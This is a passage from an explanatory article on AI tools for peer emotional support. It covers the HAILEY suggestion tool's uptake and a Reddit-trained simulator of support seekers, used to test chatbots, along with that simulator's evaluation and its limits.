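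Only 2.6% of participants always consulted HAILEY and used its suggestions, and about 22% never consulted it. This is reassuring, but a supporter can still insert a phrase that isn't specific to the post. "It must be a real struggle!" would suit thousands of posts, and if many supporters accepted it, the same sentence would appear throughout the forum. The trial compared replies one at a time, so it wouldn't have detected this repetition.

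### Using forum posts to simulate seekers

Reddit data is probably better evidence of how distressed people write than of how to answer them. Heo and colleagues therefore used 11,066 Reddit conversations to train a model to play a person seeking support. Developers can test a chatbot on this simulated seeker before real people rely on the chatbot.

The model learned to predict the seeker's next message from the conversation so far and a profile with nine features. These include how much the seeker resists advice, how much they reveal, how long their messages are and whether they swear. After basic fine-tuning, the researchers added four small sets of extra parameters and trained the model to mix them according to the profile. One set came to specialise in cooperative, open seekers and another in withdrawn ones.

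Three graduate students in clinical psychology compared the simulated seekers with those from three earlier systems. On average, the students preferred the new ones in 69.5% of comparisons for natural language, authenticity and psychological plausibility. Earlier simulators tended to produce talkative seekers who welcomed every suggestion. Such seekers make a chatbot look good but don't prepare it for people who give short answers like "idk".

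Seven chatbots did worse with the new simulated seekers. When a seeker resisted advice, chatbots often repeated apologies, and when a seeker wrote very little, they kept asking questions. Two human raters also scored the chatbots lower than they had with one of the older simulators, by 1.6 points out of 5 for suggestions and 1.9 for informativeness. Heo and colleagues take this as evidence of real weaknesses in the chatbots, but some of the drop could have another cause. A seeker who rejects advice gives a chatbot fewer chances to offer any, and a good supporter might stop offering it.

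The simulator also has limited control over its seekers. It scored an average of 0.55 out of 1 for matching the requested features, compared with 0.32 for GPT-5. Resistance and self-disclosure were among the hardest features to control. Human annotators agreed on only 57% of the psychological labels, so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as resistance.

The people seeking support in these conversations were writing to other people, and they may write differently to a chatbot. Someone who politely thanks a stranger for useless advice might tell a chatbot that its advice is useless, or might reveal something they would never post on Reddit. To find out, developers would need conversations between people and chatbots, which are much more private than forum threads.
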